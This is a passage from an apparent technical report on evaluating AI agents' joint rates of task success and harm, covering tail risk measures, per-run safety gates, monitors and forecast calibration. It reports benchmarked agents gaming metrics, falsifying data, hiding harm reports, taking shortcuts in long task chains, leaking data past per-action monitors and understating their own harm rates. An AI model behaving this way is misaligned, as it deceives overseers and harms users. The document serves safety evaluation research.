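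The exact definition of expected shortfall matters for agents because most runs do no harm. If it is calculated as the average of all losses at or above the value at risk, the result for repair E is 5, because the value at risk is 0 and the average includes every run. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) shows that definitions which agree for smooth losses can differ when losses have jumps. The safe method is to average the losses over exactly the worst 5% of runs. For E, one fifth of those runs have a loss of 500 and the rest have none, so the expected shortfall is 100.

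*READY or Not* (2026) proposes a limit on expected shortfall as a condition for deploying a company's agent. The staff must show with a chosen level of confidence that the true value, not just the estimate, is within the limit. They must also fix the loss function and the size of the tail before looking at the results. The measure is optional for tasks where a yes-or-no outcome captures the consequences well enough.

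Expected shortfall doesn't solve the selection problem, because it doesn't account for performance either. The staff should calculate it on the plans the system actually picks.

### What agent evaluations grade

No published agent evaluation appears to report how often the gravest harms occur in the best-performing runs. *AgentBoundary* (2026) comes closest. Judges grade each run's helpfulness and the safety of its tool calls on separate scales from 0 to 3, and the benchmark aims for 4,000 runs. Its main results reduce both grades to yes or no, with 2 as the cutoff. The original grades would show whether the lowest safety grade is more common among the most helpful runs, but that grade doesn't separate serious harms from catastrophic ones.

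Other evaluations grade only harm. *EvoRiskBench* (2026) scores the severity of harm in each run and publishes averages for nine combinations of model and scaffolding. Li, Fung and colleagues grade violations in ODCV-Bench from 0 to 5, where 3 is gaming a metric, 4 is falsifying data and 5 includes hiding reports of physical harm. They don't score how well the agent did the rest of its work.

Average severity is a poor guide to the gravest harms. In ODCV-Bench, Llama 4 Maverick had a violation rate of 16.2%, about half of Kimi-K2.6's 33.8%, but a higher average severity (1.68 compared with 1.34). Even if all of Llama's violations had scored 5, they would contribute only 0.81 to its average. More than half of that average therefore comes from runs scored below 3, which the rubric classes as safe or merely negligent.

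Some harm scores don't measure severity. On the 0-to-100 scale in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), the judge considers reversibility and scope, but 100 means that the agent "fully and unambiguously" did something harmful. A clear but minor deletion could therefore score 100. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the harm score in AgentHarm, a benchmark of malicious requests, measures how well the agent carried out the request. Harm and performance are then the same variable, so a correlation between them can't show whether the gravest harms are tied to the best performance.

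*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) has a more useful scale, which grades recorded actions on seven levels by whether the agent could undo them, whether they affected another party and whether they expanded the agent's privileges. Under one defense, the attack success rate was zero, but an agent could still leak data to another party through an unfiltered tool. Developers could apply this scale to the logs of existing benchmarks that also measure performance, which would take much less work than running new tests.

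### How many runs it would take

If severe harm occurs in 1 of 1,000 runs, 2,000 runs will yield about two cases on average, with a 14% chance of yielding none. Two cases in 2,000 runs are compatible with a true rate from 0.01% to 0.36%. If 1,000 runs yield no cases, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in the 40 scenarios of ODCV-Bench, but Li, Fung and colleagues calculate that its true violation rate in scenarios of that kind could be as high as 8.8%.

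Estimating tail dependence takes even more data because it depends on runs that are extreme in both performance and severity. In 5,000 runs, 50 are in the top 1% for performance. About 6 of those would also be in the top 1% for severity under the Gaussian copula, and 14 under the t copula. This difference is enough to tell the two copulas apart about 80% of the time. At the 99.9th percentile, the same 5,000 runs would contain an average of only 0.3 joint extremes under the Gaussian copula and 1.3 under the t copula.

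*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows that a false difference in tail shape can look convincing when the sample is too small. Zhou compared the tail index, a measure of how heavy the tail is, for toxic output from a language model with and without added noise. With 2,000 prompts per version, the index differed by 0.28, and the fitted curves passed a standard test. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.10 requires about 31,400 prompts per version.

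The staff also cannot safely extrapolate from small harms, which are easier to count. Wang (2026) tried this with factual errors in *ERRORQUAKE*, using a formula that seismologists use to relate the numbers of small and large earthquakes. Wang fitted it to the errors of 21 language models on easy questions and predicted how many grave errors they would make on hard ones. The prediction was within a factor of 1.5 for only four models and too low for 17. Errors of every severity were more common on the harder questions, and the size of the increase could not be predicted from the easy ones.

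### Can better agents do greater damage?

The gravest harms may be tied to the best performance because grave harm often takes skill. For example, an agent that can't find the administrator's password can't misuse it. Experts seem to expect this link too. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), their risk estimates had heavier tails at higher assumed AI capabilities. But that study concerns people who misuse AI, and the heavier tails partly reflect uncertainty about capabilities nobody has observed yet.

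The opposing argument is that capable agents avoid crude errors, such as deleting the wrong folder. Both can be true, because

P(grave harm) = P(H) × P(grave given H)

Suppose a weak agent does harm in 10% of runs and 1% of those harms are grave, so it does grave harm once per 1,000 runs. A better agent does harm in 2% of runs. It does grave harm more often than the weak agent only if more than 5% of its harms are grave.

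Wang's data suggest that this share may rise with model size. Among 11 models of the same general design, the larger ones made fewer small slips, but a higher proportion of their errors were fabrications. The correlation between size and tail slope was −0.86 with human ratings, where a lower slope means a heavier tail. With ratings by language models it was −0.56, and it changed sign when Wang included milder errors in the fit. It weakened to −0.20 after adjustment for error rates, which could be due to chance. The errors were wrong answers to factual questions, whereas an agent's harm depends on what it has access to.

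In ODCV-Bench, larger and newer models sometimes behave worse than their counterparts and sometimes better. When Li, Fung and colleagues compared the 20B and 120B versions of gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, only the larger one committed a violation in 10 runs, and only the smaller one did in 4. That gap could easily be chance. For Qwen3.6, only the larger model committed a violation in 1 run, and only the smaller one did in 13. Across nine product families, average severity clearly fell from one generation to the next in three and clearly rose in one, Grok. Developers change much more than capability between generations, so the generational comparison doesn't isolate the effect of capability.

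All of these results compare different models, so they don't show whether one agent's best runs are also its most harmful.

Publicized incidents can't show whether capable agents cause grave harm at a higher rate than weaker ones. The breach of the Medicare portal and the attacks on companies during Anthropic's tests show that capable agents can do serious harm. But weaker agents may cause fewer incidents because they handle far fewer tasks. If a capable agent does a million runs and a weak one 100,000, and both cause grave harm once in 10,000 runs, the capable agent will cause 100 incidents and the weak one 10. Journalists are also more likely to report a skillful break-in than a clumsy deletion, which would make grave harm seem tied to high performance even if it weren't. To estimate a rate, the staff need to know how many runs there were and how thoroughly someone checked the unreported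 ones.

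## From single actions to whole runs

A gate approves one action at a time, but the staff care about the whole run. Suppose an agent takes 40 actions to repair the billing job, and each action has a 0.5% chance of causing harm. A gate that limits the chance of harm to 1% per action approves all 40, yet the chance that the run causes harm can be as high as 20%.

### How small risks add up

The chance of harm in a run depends on how harmful actions are spread across runs. In every row below, the average risk per action is 0.5%.

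| How harm is spread | Chance of harm in a 40-action run |
|---|---|
| Never more than one harmful action in a run | 20% |
| Actions are independent | 18.2% |
| One task in ten is dangerous, with a 5% risk per action | 8.7% |
| All 40 actions are harmful in 0.5% of runs | 0.5% |

The first figure is the union bound, which adds the 40 separate risks of 0.5% to get 20%. The risk that a run causes harm can't exceed this, however the actions depend on each other. If the actions are independent, the run is harmless only when all 40 actions are, so the risk is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or 18.2%. If they are strongly dependent, the risk can be far lower, because the same number of harmful actions is concentrated in fewer runs.

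The chain rule covers all of these cases. Let hₜ be the probability that action t causes harm, given that none of the earlier actions did. Then

P(no harm in the run) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

This doesn't assume independence, because each hₜ is conditional on the history. When one task in ten is dangerous, h₁ is 0.5%. After 39 harmless actions, the task is probably not dangerous, so h₄₀ is about 0.07%. History can also raise the risk, for example once the agent has found the administrator's password.

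If a gate keeps every hₜ at or below a limit h, whatever the history, the chance of harm in a run of n actions is at most 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ. To keep this chance below 1% over 40 actions, h would have to be about 0.025%, or one in 4,000.

### Why recovery helps success more than safety

An agent usually has to get many steps right to succeed, but a single wrong step can be enough to cause harm. If each of 40 steps works 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the task, the agent succeeds in 67% of runs. But agents can often correct a mistake. With one independent retry per step, each step works 99.99% of the time and the success rate rises to 99.6%.

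A retry can't undo a file leak, and it adds another action that could do harm. Better recovery can therefore make long runs succeed almost every time without making them any safer.

Mixing short and long tasks can create a misleading link between success and harm, as mixing easy and hard tasks did. Suppose half of an agent's tasks take 5 steps and half take 40. Each step has a 99% chance of working, with no retries, and a 0.5% chance of causing harm. Even if success and harm are independent among tasks of the same length, harm occurs in 9% of successful tasks and 16% of failed tasks overall.

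### Exploits in longer chains

Thaman linked up to seven steps, each using the output of the one before, to test whether agents take more shortcuts in longer tasks. In a log task, for example, the agent had to find an unusual period, extract identifiers from it and match them to other records. Exploit rates were low for one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then leveled off. The average at five steps was 8.1%, compared with 2.3% for chains of simpler tasks.

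A constant risk per step would produce a steadier rise. Thaman attributes the jump to the agent no longer being able to verify its own work, because the fifth step is the first that the grader checks against hidden data. In the chain rule, h₅ would then be higher than the risks before it. The leveling off would make sense if most of the agents willing to take a shortcut had taken one by then.

However, each of the 13 models ran only five chains of each length, so 8.1% is about five of 65 chains, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 2.5% to 17%. Chance could explain part of the jump, although Thaman reports the jump in all four kinds of task.

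### Harm that no single action causes

*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes an agent that reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it outside the company. Each action is acceptable on its own, but together they leak confidential data. A gate that judges each action in isolation might estimate zero risk for each. Those estimates add up to zero, but their sum is not a valid bound on the run's risk, because the union bound requires each action's true risk in the run where it occurs.

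Testing actions one by one can't find these combinations, and testing all combinations is impractical. A run of 40 actions contains 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three.

*SciTrace* (2026) looked for such cases among agents that do scientific research. It collected runs in which a monitor had approved every tool call but GPT-4o judged the whole run unsafe. A second check that considered the sequence of calls caught 78.8% of these runs. In one biology task, the first monitor approved each of three related requests about a pathogen. The second check blocked the third request and redirected the agent to a harmless organism.

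A cruder remedy is to limit how many actions an agent may take on its own. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) proposes this to address the risk of human extinction and other global catastrophes. Developers could allow T consecutive actions once they have enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk. After T actions, the agent would need human supervision to continue. The rule doesn't require anyone to observe the full state of the world, which is impossible in open-ended settings.

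Osogami acknowledges that length does not directly measure risk, and argues only that the number of possible dangerous sequences grows with length. A cap on length is a weak safeguard against ordinary harms, since the leak above takes three actions and many harmless repairs take far more.

### One limit for the whole run

*G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) limits harm per run instead of per action. The staff choose a risk budget, such as harm in at most 5% of runs. The method then uses past runs to set one threshold for a risk score, rather than dividing the budget among the actions. The gate stops the run before the first action that scores above the threshold.

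The past runs must come from an agent without a gate. For each possible threshold, the system replays every run up to the point where the gate would have stopped it. It then checks a ledger of the harmful events in all the actions executed so far. A single harmful event makes the run harmful, even if the agent later repairs the damage.

The system then chooses the threshold by conformal risk control, applied to whole runs instead of single actions. With 492 past runs and a 5% budget, at most 23 of those runs may be harmful. The past and future runs must be exchangeable, but actions within a run may depend on each other in any way.

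A graph determines which earlier records affect the score. Each node is either an executed action with its result or the proposed action. An edge connects two nodes if, for example, they share an account number or the later one reuses exact text from the earlier one. When a path leads from a private source to an outgoing action, the score uses only the records on such paths. For the leaked summary, these would be the file, the summary and the email, but not an unrelated web search. The path itself adds 0.52 to the score, which runs from 0 to 1.

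The gate needs this history to avoid stopping harmless work. Suppose 20% of runs end in a harmful email, the rest end in a harmless one, and the gate can't distinguish the two. To meet a 5% budget, it must stop at least three-quarters of the harmful emails, and therefore at least three-quarters of the harmless ones too.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool outputs may contain malicious instructions. They recorded 984 runs with each of two 14-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Without a gate, 13.3% of the Qwen2.5 runs and 22.5% of the Qwen3 runs were harmful. When the researchers used a gate to limit the share of harmful steps to 5%, Qwen2.5 stayed within the limit, but 13.3% of its runs were still harmful. The gate did not reduce this share because dividing one harmful event by a run's many steps gives a low rate.

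With G-CARB and a 5% budget, harm fell to 3.5% of runs for Qwen2.5 and 4.1% for Qwen3, but the gate also prevented much of the useful work. A version that scored the same number of randomly chosen records performed about as well, so the graph did not account for the result. With random records, Qwen2.5 completed 17% of its tasks, compared with 44% without a gate. The gate stopped 99% of Qwen3's runs, and the model completed almost no tasks. In most comparisons, both versions did better than scoring the full history, probably because any private record in view raises the score, even if it is unrelated to the proposed action.

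The graph did help on a constructed set of 80 leaks and 240 harmless runs that resembled them. Every version of the gate stopped all the leaks. G-CARB stopped none of the harmless runs, while the full-history version stopped a third and the random version two-thirds.

These leaks left a traceable identifier or exact text in the outgoing message. When the researchers removed both, the gate missed every leak. A summary in the agent's own words might contain neither, so the gate could let it through. The AgentDojo ledger also uses exact markers to detect private data in outgoing messages, so it might not count that leak. The guarantee covers only the harm that the ledger counts.

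The recorded runs also contain no warnings or retries, so the guarantee holds only for a gate that does nothing until it stops the run. Yu and colleagues don't report how many runs were both successful and harmless.

### What happens after a block

Many real gates let the agent try again. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how retrying affects the outcome of a run. It tested two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline and 115 retail tasks. Each model worked without a gate, with a gate that made general checks, and with a gate that also had the company's policy. The study ran every combination of model, task and gate condition three times, for a total of 2,970 runs.

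A run counted as harmful if the agent broke a mandatory procedure, such as changing a booking before verifying the customer's identity. When an action was blocked, the agent received the reason and could revise the action.

| | Success, no gate | Success, policy gate | Harmless success, no gate | Harmless success, policy gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
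| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The gates intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions, with the highest rate for GPT-OSS-20B in retail. But harmless success stayed below 5% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, domain and setup. The exception was GLM-4-9B on airline tasks with the general gate, at 5.3%.

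The two results use different units. The 94% is measured over proposed actions, but one miss is enough to make a whole run harmful. If misses are independent, an agent that proposes ten violations gets at least one past such a gate 46% of the time.

Rates of harmless success were already between 0% and 2.6% without a gate, and adding either gate left them unchanged or raised them slightly, so the gates didn't cause the low rates. The study is good evidence that blocking actions didn't make these agents work safely, but it doesn't show that blocking prevented safe work.

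Runs with neither a block nor a software error succeeded 21.3% of the time, compared with 18.7% for runs with blocks alone and 7.7% for runs with both. These successes include harmful ones, and difficult tasks probably produce more blocks and errors, so the differences don't measure the effect of a block. With the extra planning, checking and revision, runs used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

Stronger agents may recover better when an action is denied. OpenAI reports that Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of its denials, whereas both models in this study completed less than 30% of their tasks in every setup.

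*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, found no independent replication of the Verifier Tax figures and gave the evidence its lowest certainty rating. According to the survey's summary of the finding, enforcement reduces harmless success, but the published rates contradict this. The survey also cites BeSafe-Bench as evidence of a similar gap between safe actions and safe tasks, but that benchmark had no gate to block actions.

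### Three ways to control a run

Per-action limits are the simplest design. A second design limits the total risk of harm over each run, for example to 5%. Before each action, the gate estimates the action's risk given the history. If that risk exceeds what remains of the limit, the gate stops the run. Otherwise, it subtracts the risk from the remainder and allows the action.

If the estimates are right, the chance of harm in a run can't exceed the 5% budget, because that chance equals the average total estimated risk of the actions taken up to the first harm. The budget allows one action with a 4% risk if the others are nearly harmless. Splitting it equally among 40 actions would allow only 0.125% each and block that action.

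A third design forecasts the final outcome of the run and updates the forecast after every step. The forecast gives a probability for each of the four combinations of success and harm.

| | Per-action limit | Budget spent over the run | Updated forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it estimates | Harm from one action | Harm from each action, given the history | All four outcomes of the run |
| Does it limit harm per run? | Only loosely, unless the limit is very strict | Yes, if the estimates are right | Only with an added limit on P(H) |
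| Does success affect the decision? | Only with a separate minimum | No | Yes |

Suppose the staff ask an agent to summarize customer complaints and email the summary to an outside consultant. In 70 of 100 past runs, the agent used an anonymous report. In the other 30, it read the full customer file, and 12 of the resulting drafts contained personal details. The staff value a harmless success at 10, a harmful success at −70, a harmful failure at −50 and a harmless failure at 0.

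| What has happened so far | Past runs | Harmless success | Harmful success | Harmful failure | Harmless failure | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 79 | 8 | 1 | 12 | 1.8 |
| Agent used the anonymous report | 70 | 63 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 9.0 |
| Agent read the customer file | 30 | 16 | 8 | 1 | 5 | −15.0 |
| Then wrote a draft without personal details | 18 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 7.8 |
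| Then wrote a draft with personal details | 12 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 1 | −49.2 |

With a 15% harm limit, a gate that checks only the current action approves every action. Reading and drafting harm nobody, and only about a tenth of the emails cause harm.

When the agent opens the customer file, the forecast falls from 1.8 to −15, which is below the value of stopping there, 0. Waiting is still better, because writing a draft is harmless and the gate can inspect it before the email goes out. If the gate waits and stops only the 12 runs with personal details, the 30 runs are worth an average of 4.7.

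Across all 100 runs, the average score is 1.8 without a gate, 6.3 if the gate stops the run whenever the agent opens the file, and 7.7 if it waits for the draft. The forecast of −15 was accurate for a run that nobody would check again, but the gate would check this one again. A forecast used for decisions should therefore account for what the gate will do later.

A budget with good estimates would stop the same 12 runs, because the email would use far more than 5%. The two designs differ when a run has become unlikely to succeed, because a forecast can favor stopping the run even if it has barely used its budget.

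They also differ after harm has occurred, when a budget for the chance of any harm can't help the agent decide whether to finish the task. Only the two harmful outcomes remain possible. With these values, finishing makes things worse by 20, so the agent should stop. If the staff valued a harmful success at −20, the agent should finish instead, provided that doing so caused no further harm.

Forecasts need a lot of data, because each new detail leaves fewer comparable runs. In the example, 9 of the 12 runs with personal details ended in harm, which is compatible with a true harm rate from 43% to 95%. The gate would need a model that generalizes from similar but not identical runs.

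Dhodapkar and Pishori built a simple forecaster that predicts only harm. It assigns the run to one of five risk levels, based on what data the agent has accessed, which tools it has used and whether its actions are reversible. It then looks up how often runs at that level, on the same type of task, reached a violation within five steps. In communication tasks, 85% did so even at the second-lowest level, while in system administration and debugging the rate was below 5% at every level.

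On 72 test runs, the forecaster caught 36 of 38 violations, an average of 3.7 steps in advance, and wrongly flagged 4 of 34 safe runs. A language model that judged each action without the history caught 20 and wrongly flagged 13.

However, the type of task may account for nearly all of this success. In the full set of 357 runs, violations occurred in every communication run and 80% of data-handling runs, but in only 3% to 4% of runs of other types. A rule that flagged all communication and data-handling runs before the first action would have caught 97% of the violations and wrongly flagged 12% of the safe runs, which is about as good as the forecaster.

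The violation labels are also crude. They depend mostly on which tools and files the agent used, so an agent that removed all personal details before sending an email could still count as having leaked them.

More sophisticated detectors may not transfer well to new tasks. In *Agent Safety From Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) trained classifiers to detect harmful runs from a language model's internal activity. Across six benchmarks, their best classifiers had a macro-F1 of 86.2, on a scale from 0 to 100 that penalizes both missed harms and false alarms. The strongest open safety model scored 62.3. When the tested benchmark was left out of training, the classifiers scored 65.7 and the safety model 61.1, so most of the advantage disappeared.

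## How to score and check joint predictions

A forecast of the four outcomes, such as the one for the emailed summary, helps a gate only if its probabilities are accurate. One run can't show whether they are, because harmful success can happen even when a forecaster accurately gives it a 10% chance. The staff need a score they can average over many runs, and checks that show which kind of error the forecaster makes.

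### A score for four probabilities

A joint prediction consists of four probabilities, one for each outcome cell, that sum to one. A scoring rule compares them with the outcome that occurred. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster can't improve its expected score by reporting probabilities other than the ones it believes. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

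Some intuitive scoring rules are not proper. Suppose the staff reward a forecaster with the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. For repair A, on average, the honest forecast earns 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66, but a forecast that harmless success is certain earns 0.8. Training with this rule would teach a forecaster to rule out harm.

The logarithmic and Brier scores are both strictly proper. They are written here as penalties, so lower is better, and p is the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred:

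logarithmic penalty = −ln(p)

Brier penalty = (1 − p)² + the sum of the squares of the other three probabilities

The Brier and logarithmic scores penalize errors on rare outcomes very differently. Suppose harmful success occurs in 1% of runs, but a forecaster gives it a probability of zero and adds the 1% to harmless success. This error adds only 0.0002 per run to the average Brier score, but the logarithmic penalty is infinite the first time a harmful success occurs. Developers can avoid infinite penalties by setting a minimum above zero for each probability.

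Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they come from the same set of cases. Even a perfect forecaster has an average logarithmic penalty of 0.64 on repair A and 0.80 on repair B, because B's outcomes are harder to predict.

### What assuming independence costs

Scoring success and harm separately can't reward a forecaster for knowing the joint probability. The success score depends on P(S) and whether the run succeeded, and the harm score on P(H) and whether there was harm. Neither uses P(S and H), so two forecasters with the same P(S) and P(H) get identical scores in every run, even if only one knows how often success and harm coincide.

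With the logarithmic score, the separate penalties for the success and harm forecasts add up to the penalty for a joint forecast that assumes independence, because −ln P(S) − ln P(H) = −ln[P(S) × P(H)].

| Average penalty per run | Repair A | Repair B |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, exact joint forecast | 0.639 | 0.802 |
| Logarithmic, exact marginals and independence | 0.825 | 0.825 |
| Logarithmic, cost of assuming independence | 0.186 | 0.024 |
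| Brier, exact joint forecast | 0.340 | 0.460 |
| Brier, exact marginals and independence | 0.366 | 0.462 |
| Brier, cost of assuming independence | 0.026 | 0.002 |

The logarithmic cost is the mutual information between success and harm, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. If p is now the true probability of a cell and q is the product of the marginals for that cell,

mutual information = sum over the four cells of p × ln(p / q)

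For A, this is 0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.72) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.02) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.18) = 0.186 nats. The cell with zero probability adds nothing. A gap of 0.186 nats means that, on geometric average, the exact forecast gave the actual outcome about 1.2 times the probability that the independence forecast gave it. For B, the factor is only 1.02. The gap in expected Brier score is four times the squared covariance.

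The error is harder to detect in B, where all the harm occurs in successes. Successes make up 80% of runs, so they would contain 80% of harmful runs even if success and harm were independent. The staff would have to see 14 harmful runs, all successes, before chance became an unlikely explanation (0.8¹⁴ is 4.4%). In A, all the harm occurs in failures, which make up only 20% of runs, so two harmful runs are enough (0.2² is 4%).

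If harm occurs in 10% of runs, the staff need about 29 labeled runs of A and about 170 of B to have an 80% chance of seeing that many harmful runs. These figures assume that they already know P(S) and which direction to test.

Chance alone makes the mutual information estimate positive, so the staff can't just check that it is above zero. For 100 runs of unrelated events, the estimate averages about 0.005. *Circuits of LLM Classifiers* (2026) avoids this problem by shuffling the answers of eight classifiers independently, which keeps each one's answer frequencies but removes any link between them. The real answers were more strongly linked than the shuffled ones for only one of the 20 prompts, about what chance would produce. Across prompts, however, the answers were correlated. The staff could shuffle harm labels in the same way, but to measure the within-task association, they would need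 to shuffle only among runs of the same task.

### Do the probabilities fit together?

The first check doesn't require outcome data. Suppose the staff ask a model for three probabilities separately, and it gives 80% for success, 10% for harm and 15% for harmful success. These answers violate the Fréchet bounds, because harmful success can't be more likely than harm.

A gambler could exploit the mistake by buying a ticket for 0.10 that pays 1 if there is harm, and selling a ticket for 0.15 that pays 1 if there is harmful success. The gambler gains at least 0.05 whatever happens. The two stakes add up to 2, so the guaranteed profit is 0.025 per unit staked.

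In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) use this guaranteed profit to measure incoherence. They asked 15 models for the probabilities of 14 events about a stock's next daily return, with each question in a separate session. The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate.

They then asked GPT-OSS-120B about two stocks at once. Adding questions about joint outcomes raised the profit by 0.0024, which is more than the model's average profit on the single-stock questions. Adding questions can never lower this measure, so part of the increase could come just from asking more of them. But with the number of questions held fixed, coherence was also worse when the questions were more closely related. This is probably the closest published test to a joint forecast of success and harm,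 although it concerns stock returns.

The wording of a question can matter even more. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked two models whether a label applied and, separately, whether it did not. The two probabilities should sum to one. For Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, the sum was off by 0.064 on average. For Qwen3.8-27B, it was off by 0.122 when the model wrote out its probabilities and by 0.293 when the researchers read them from its next-word probabilities. With the second method, Qwen rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. A gate built this way could reject both "this action will cause harm" and "this action will not cause harm", so its verdict would depend on which question the designer chose.

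Designers can avoid most of this by requesting all four cells in one answer and requiring them to sum to one. Correcting separate answers afterwards is riskier. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) warns that a naive correction can improve one forecast at the expense of another. In the example above, lowering the probability of harmful success from 15% to 10% would be a mistake if the 10% estimate for harm was the wrong one.

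Checking success and two kinds of harm in pairs is not enough to show that their probabilities are coherent. If each of the three events has a probability of 50% and no two ever occur together, every pair is coherent, but the three probabilities add up to 150%. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) notes the same limit of pairwise tests.

Coherent forecasts can still be wrong. The independence forecast passes all of these checks for both repairs.

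### Is each marginal calibrated?

If a forecaster's success estimates are calibrated, about 80% of the runs it gives an 80% chance of success will succeed. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested calibration on 100 software tasks. A second copy of each model explored the code and estimated the agent's chance of success, either before the agent started or after it proposed a solution.

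| | Predicted success, after | Actual success | Ranking, before | Ranking, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The ranking columns give the probability that a solved task received a higher estimate than an unsolved one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Seeing the finished work did not help, perhaps because a plausible-looking solution reassured the reviewer. However, the differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

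Overconfidence is easier to fix than poor ranking. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a standard statistical correction reduced the average calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But such a correction only rescales the estimates, so it can't separate good solutions from bad ones any better. Most of the corrected estimates would be fairly close to 35%, so a gate that required a 75% chance of success would block nearly everything.

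Newer models are still overconfident. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models read only the description of a terminal task and estimated their chance of solving it. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 points on one benchmark and 15 on a harder one, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated by 38 and 41. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that models chose which tasks to attempt roughly rationally given their estimates, and that their bad decisions came from estimates that were too optimistic.

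Training can help an agent predict its own failures. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded a small agent for confidence that matched its results. The agent learned to recognize the tasks it would fail, but not which of several attempts at the same task would fail. A gate that has to choose between two plans for the same task needs to distinguish between attempts.

Estimates of harm are less developed, and many are not probabilities. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had seven models predict whether an agent's current or later actions would be risky. Each prediction included a yes-or-no label, a list of the rules the model expected the agent to break and a written reason, but no probability. Some models had fairly high accuracy but missed many risky cases. This can happen when risk is uncommon.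 If 5% of actions are risky, a model that never predicts risk is 95% accurate. Predictions were also worse for actions further in the future.

The researchers then tested four models with a gate that blocked actions with predicted risks. Safety scores rose for all four on office-style tasks, but the rate of confirmed harmless success fell for three of them on household tasks. Some of the safety gains remained even when the researchers corrupted the predictions, so a higher safety score does not prove that the predictions were accurate.

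Asking a model how often it causes harm isn't reliable either. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models to predict their own rates of behaviors such as policy violations and reward hacking. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions had a correlation of 0.04 with the measured rates. Showing them the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but their predictions for "capable AI agents in general" matched their own measured rates just as well (0.28). The measured behavior of other models predicted those rates much better (0.53). For harmful behaviors, models predicted rates 15 points lower for themselves than for a generic agent.

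If a model both overestimates its success and underestimates its harm, the two errors will usually combine to inflate its forecast of harmless success.

Dedicated harm estimators can do better, at least on narrow tests. *NEXUS* (2026) estimates the risk of an agent's plan from nine features, such as the plan's length and whether it contains irreversible steps. Recalibration cut its calibration error by a factor of about 6.5, but the benchmark had only 428 synthetic cases, with about 64 used for testing.

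### When both marginals are right and the joint is wrong

Suppose a forecaster mistakenly swaps the probabilities for repairs A and B. The staff run each repair 100 times.

| | Successes, predicted / actual | Harmful runs, predicted / actual | Harmful successes, predicted / actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair A | 80 / 80 | 10 / 10 | 10 / 0 |
| Repair B | 80 / 80 | 10 / 10 | 0 / 10 |
| Total | 160 / 160 | 20 / 20 | 10 / 10 |

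Both marginals are perfectly calibrated. Even the total number of harmful successes is right, although the forecast is wrong for both repairs.

The staff can find the error by checking the conditional risks. They should group the successful runs by predicted P(H given S) and compare each group's prediction with its actual rate of harm. The runs predicted at 12.5% have no harm, and the runs predicted at 0% have harm in 12.5% of cases. The staff should do the same for failed runs, where the forecaster predicts 0% for A and the true rate is 50%.

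If a forecaster gives each run the right P(S), P(H given S) and P(H given failure), all four cells for that run are right. Grouping runs by one of these numbers at a time is a weaker test, because errors can cancel out within a group.

None of the studies above had a model forecast all four outcomes of an agent's run, and there doesn't seem to be a published test that does. Some of the data for one already exist. Zhao, Liu and colleagues recorded both task success and harm in their household tasks, but the models predicted only risk. Without predictions, GPT-5.6-Terra completed 97.5% of the tasks, but only 27.5% of its runs were confirmed harmless successes.

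A technique from text safety could supply training targets for joint predictions. *ProbGuard* (2026) predicts whether a partly written response will become unsafe. Its training target is the estimated share of unsafe responses among many continuations from the same point. Developers could continue an agent's run many times from one point in a sandbox and label each continuation for both success and harm. They could then directly estimate the probability of each of the four combinations.

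*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) checks joint predictions partly by scoring quantities that depend on several variables, such as wind speed, which combines east-west and north-south components. For an agent, the corresponding quantity could be the probability of harmless success or the expected utility.

### Calibration among approved actions

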